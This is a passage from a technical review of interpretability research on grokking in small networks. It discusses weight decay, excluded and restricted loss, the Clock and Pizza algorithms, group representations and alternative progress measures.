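But weight decay alone doesn't determine the speed. Balcells found that the sum of squared weights was about 3.5 times larger after memorization than after grokking. With the main run's settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so acting alone it would produce that reduction in about 630 steps. The actual decline took more than 10,000 steps. The training loss counteracts weight decay while the weights are still needed to fit the training data, so the speed probably depends on how quickly the generalizing circuit can replace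 the memorized answers.

Some networks also grok while their weights grow. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues (2023) in which networks learned modular addition without weight decay and their weight norm increased during the transition. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same pattern on modular arithmetic. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent tends towards the generalizing circuit on its own, and that weight decay reinforces this tendency.

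Even with strong weight decay, the total size of the weights can be a poor guide to the competition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows a two-layer network learning addition modulo 23 from 75% of the pairs. The network's weights keep growing during the first sharp drop in test loss, because the dominant frequency in each neuron grows faster than weight decay removes the others. Weight decay becomes the stronger force only after about step 10,000. The steady fall in squared weights during circuit formation may therefore be specific to Nanda and colleagues' set-up, and other networks could form the same kind of circuit without that fall.

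## Where the two losses mislead or do not carry over

Excluded and restricted loss both use key frequencies taken from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this reliance on hindsight as typical of progress measures.

Because the five frequencies are chosen from the trained network, part of the result is guaranteed. The final network depends on those frequencies, so its excluded loss has to end high, whatever happens earlier in training. But the choice of frequencies does not determine when the loss rises. Excluded loss could have jumped together with test accuracy, but in the main run it began to rise 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell.

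### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

The final set of frequencies can also be the wrong one for an earlier checkpoint. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of training runs, includes a network much like Nanda and colleagues' that ended with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44. Frequency 25 made up 7% of its embedding at epoch 12,000, after test accuracy had passed 90%, and then shrank away. Frequency 6 reached 2.8% by epoch 9,000 and fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. If these two frequencies reached the logits, restricted loss based on the final four would discard them while they were active. Excluded loss would keep them, and their effect would be mistaken for memorization.

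An earlier run with the same settings, random seed and data split kept frequency 6 and ended with five frequencies. 575-lab attributes the difference to the GPU adding numbers in an order that varies between sessions, which causes rounding differences that grow over 40,000 training steps. So a run's key frequencies can't be known in advance, even from an earlier run with the same setup.

Scanning all 56 frequencies avoids this problem but still relies on some hindsight, because somebody had to reverse-engineer a grokked network to learn that Fourier frequencies were worth scanning. This hindsight does little harm when the aim is to explain a past run.

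Forecasting when performance will jump is harder, because Nanda and colleagues say they have no general theory of how far a measure must move first. The length of circuit formation also varies. It lasted about 8,000 epochs in their main run and about 85,000 in a network that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained to combine permutations of five objects. Someone watching excluded loss rise would know that something was forming, but not how long it would take.

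### Two algorithms with the same restricted loss

A network can add with a few frequencies without using the Fourier multiplication algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. With ordinary attention, the network used the Fourier multiplication algorithm (the Clock). When they fixed the attention weights at a constant, attention could no longer multiply, and the network used a different method (the Pizza).

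The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between a and b lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum (or directly opposite). All pairs with the same sum share this line. ReLU neurons can work out which line it is from absolute values, with no multiplication. At frequency k, the resulting logit for answer c is

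|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The Pizza logit is the Clock's logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint of a and b from the circle's centre. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this distance is small, so the logits are weak and noise can outweigh them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

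Restricted loss hides this weakness. Its projection averages over all pairs that share a sum, and among those pairs a−b takes every value modulo 113 exactly once. The average of the first factor is therefore the same for every sum and every frequency:

(1/113) · Σ |cos(πkd/113)| ≈ 2/π ≈ 0.637

where d runs from 0 to 112. The projection turns the Pizza's logits into the Clock's logits multiplied by 0.637. A Pizza network with coefficients of 11 would thus have practically the same restricted loss as a Clock network with coefficients of 7, even if the Pizza network did much worse on nearly opposite pairs.

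Excluded loss does differ between Clock and Pizza networks. Removing the key-frequency waves leaves nothing of a pure Clock network's logits, but in a Pizza network it leaves the variation of the first factor around its average. When a = b, that factor is 1 at every frequency, and 0.363 remains after the removal. With coefficients of 11 at the main network's five frequencies, the right answer's logit would still lead by about 9.6, so the network would answer these pairs correctly even without the key-frequency waves. On pairs where the first factor is below average, the remainder lowers the right answer's logit.

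Removing 20 or 40 components instead of ten wouldn't help, because most of the remainder is waves that depend only on a or only on b, at twice the key frequencies. But an excluded loss above chance can't identify a Pizza network, because ordinary noise also raises it above chance.

The fit to the logits is more informative. Cosines of w_k(a+b−c) can explain only 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in pure Pizza logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, got the same figure from artificial Pizza logits. The cosines explain 95% for the main network of Nanda and colleagues, so it is not a pure Pizza network. By a rough calculation, though, a blend could reach 95% even if the Pizza algorithm produced nearly half of its projected signal.

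A measure called distance irrelevance separates the two methods directly. It is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a−b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's spread over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

The choice of algorithm may not matter much for dating when a general solution appears, because both algorithms generalize and use the key frequencies. But a falling restricted loss is not evidence for the Fourier multiplication algorithm in particular. Anyone claiming that a network uses that algorithm should also report distance irrelevance.

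### When the other frequencies matter

Both losses rely on the assumption that frequencies outside the key set contribute only noise or memorized answers. This assumption fails for modular subtraction. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on one-layer transformers trained on several operations modulo 97. Subtraction produced a sparse embedding much like that of addition, but an asymmetric neuron-logit map. The paper also identifies "dependent" frequencies outside the key set that still matter to the network's performance. Computing restricted loss removes these along with the noise, and the resulting loss was much higher.

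In principle, subtraction needs no extra frequencies, because it is the same as adding −b, and replacing b with −b only flips the sign of its sine. But unlike a sum, a difference changes sign when a and b are swapped, so a network with one embedding table for both numbers must treat the two positions differently. This may explain the extra frequencies.

Furuta and colleagues found that a network trained on modular multiplication uses all frequencies about equally, so there is no small set of key frequencies. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. The network may therefore use waves in the exponent, each of which spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. Relabelling the numbers by their exponents might restore a small set of key frequencies, and both losses could then work again.

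Even for addition, the training method affects how many frequencies a network needs. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies. They kept only the strongest frequencies in the input weights and counted how many the network needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimizer needed 6.7 on average. Those trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the output towards the target and each layer learns from the correction, needed 9.3.

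A related experiment rescaled the gradients so that every neuron's gradient had the same size. The table gives test accuracy by the number of frequencies kept.

| Training method and frequencies kept | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, strongest | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation, random | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Equalized gradients, strongest | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

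Accuracy climbs gradually, with no obvious cut-off between key frequencies and the rest. A cut-off at eight would make the network with equalized gradients seem to rely less on Fourier frequencies, although it actually spreads its computation over more of them.

These tests filter the inputs rather than the logits, so they are not restricted losses, and a small modulus has few frequencies, which limits how sparse a solution can be. Still, they suggest that the clean split in Nanda and colleagues' main network depends partly on how it was trained. Plotting restricted loss against the number of frequencies kept would avoid an arbitrary cut-off.

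Even if an analysis leaves much of the logit variance unexplained, it hasn't necessarily missed an algorithm. Cosines of w_k(a+b−c) explained only 57% of the logit variance in the backpropagation networks. But when Sager and colleagues fitted those cosines on the training pairs alone, the fitted function classified every held-out pair correctly. The unexplained parts of the logits correlated at only 0.235 between networks with different starting weights, so there is little sign of a second shared method.

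### From frequencies to other groups

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to find. Chughtai and colleagues, who include Nanda and Chan, cite this limitation and try to overcome it. They replace modular addition with composition in a group, a set whose elements can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. The numbers modulo 113 under addition form one group, and the 120 permutations of five objects form another, called S5.

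The counterpart of a frequency is a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, frequency k assigns to x the matrix that rotates the plane by w_k·x. Chughtai and colleagues propose that, in general, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. It scores c by the sum of the diagonal entries of the result, which is largest when c is the right answer. For a rotation, that sum is 2·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case.

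Both losses then carry over, with key representations in place of key frequencies. To compute them, Chughtai and colleagues kept or removed the part of the MLP activations that corresponds to the matrix of the combined element. In their main S5 network, the excluded loss again rose long before the test loss fell. They repeated the final measurements on seven groups, with four seeds for each of two architectures. The table shows averages for transformers on four of these groups.

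| Group | Chance loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 4.73 | 2.67·10⁻⁷ | 9.42 | 2.12·10⁻² |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 4.77 | 3.20·10⁻⁶ | 46.42 | 2.82·10⁻⁵ |
| Permutations of five objects (S5) | 4.79 | 1.43·10⁻⁷ | 17.77 | 4.44·10⁻⁹ |
| Permutations of six objects (S6) | 6.58 | 2.21·10⁻⁶ | 291.67 | 1.05·10⁻⁶ |

Removing the key representations ruins performance in every network. Once excluded loss is above the chance level, its size mainly reflects how strongly the network's remaining logits favor wrong answers. An excluded loss of 292 therefore doesn't mean that a network depends on the key representations 30 times as much as one with a loss of 9.

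The restricted loss for addition modulo 113 is about 80,000 times the test loss, even though Nanda and colleagues found a restricted loss below the test loss on the same task with the same architecture. Accuracy probably drops only slightly, since a loss of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right answer.

The switch from logits to activations can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues also restricted their model's neuron activations to waves in a+b, and the loss fell by 77%. A missing constant is one possible cause, since the average activations also contribute to each answer's logit. Restricted losses from different implementations are not comparable without checking exactly what each one keeps.

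Training can also have more than three phases. In another S5 run, the test loss fell, levelled off, and fell again after the network learned a further representation around epoch 100,000. A single pair of curves would merge the two transitions, so Chughtai and colleagues also plot the losses separately for each representation in their main run.

### A rival account of the permutation networks

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the S5 set-up and reached a different conclusion. In its account, the neurons sort permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put object 2 in position 4. A neuron receives one number from each of the two input permutations. These numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset, and otherwise the neuron can fire. The network scores each candidate answer by how many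 cosets it shares with the right answer.

They found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, which records whether a permutation is even or odd. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a cleaner test of coset membership. The average loss fell from 1.97·10⁻⁶ to 3.69·10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict.

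This weakens the case for the matrix algorithm much more than the case for the two losses. The number of shared cosets correlates with the same diagonal sums that Chughtai and colleagues found in the logits, and Stander and colleagues agree that the components concentrated on these representations are essential to performance. The losses would therefore behave much the same under either account. As with the Clock and the Pizza, they can be used to locate the part of a network that generalizes without showing which algorithm it uses.

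Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested explanations more strictly by turning each one into a proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The proof had to take less computation than trying every input. The two earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. An explanation that combined them with newly found structure guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks, and did so three times faster than brute force. Unlike a successful ablation, such a proof requires knowing how the network's components produce the answer.

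### Other measures of progress

Researchers can define the two losses without first inspecting a trained network, but only if they already know the pattern that the network should learn. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts both losses to a task whose correct rule forms a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of inputs. In this task, the rule defines the component to keep or remove.

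Furuta and colleagues propose two measures that don't require a list of key frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density is the fraction of cosine and sine components in a weight matrix that are more than half as large as the largest component of the same type. A matrix with five equally strong frequencies out of 56 and nothing else would score 5/56, or about 0.09. Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the smaller of the cosine and sine components at each frequency by the larger, then averages the results, so it is low when one is much larger than the other.

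One or both measures fall as test accuracy improves. The density works well for addition and the ratio for multiplication, so one has to know which to watch. Some polynomials that don't factorize show no clear pattern in either. Both measures only describe the weights, so they don't test causation as ablation does.

Liu (2026), in *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, tried to condense the Fourier structure into a single score. According to theory, a neuron's output wave should have twice the phase (starting angle) of its input wave. The score measures how closely each neuron meets this condition, and neurons with large weights count more. In the main run, on addition modulo 23, the score peaked at epoch 9,400, shortly before test accuracy reached 95% at epoch 10,400.

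The score peaks early, which looks promising, but it did not outperform simpler quantities. Its correlation with test accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the overall size of the weights. Adding a version of the score that ignores weight size to a model based on magnitudes alone improved the explained variance by 0.7 percentage points, and that version's coefficient had the wrong sign. Liu concludes that the score is a useful observation but not yet an explanation. The same comparison is worth making for excluded and restricted loss, since weight size also changes throughout grokking.

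*Two Speeds of Learning* proposes more general measures that detect hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and group composition without any analysis of the individual task. They are harder than excluded and restricted loss to interpret in terms of the learned algorithm.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, instead track whether a network has learned the symmetries of its task. In addition, for example, swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged. They report that their measure predicts the onset of generalization in several kinds of task. In their account, networks generalize while they acquire these symmetries and only afterwards organize their representations into a simple geometry. If that order holds for modular addition, measures of Fourier sparsity would tend to lag behind generalization, which is consistent with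 the Gini coefficient rising sharply only during cleanup.
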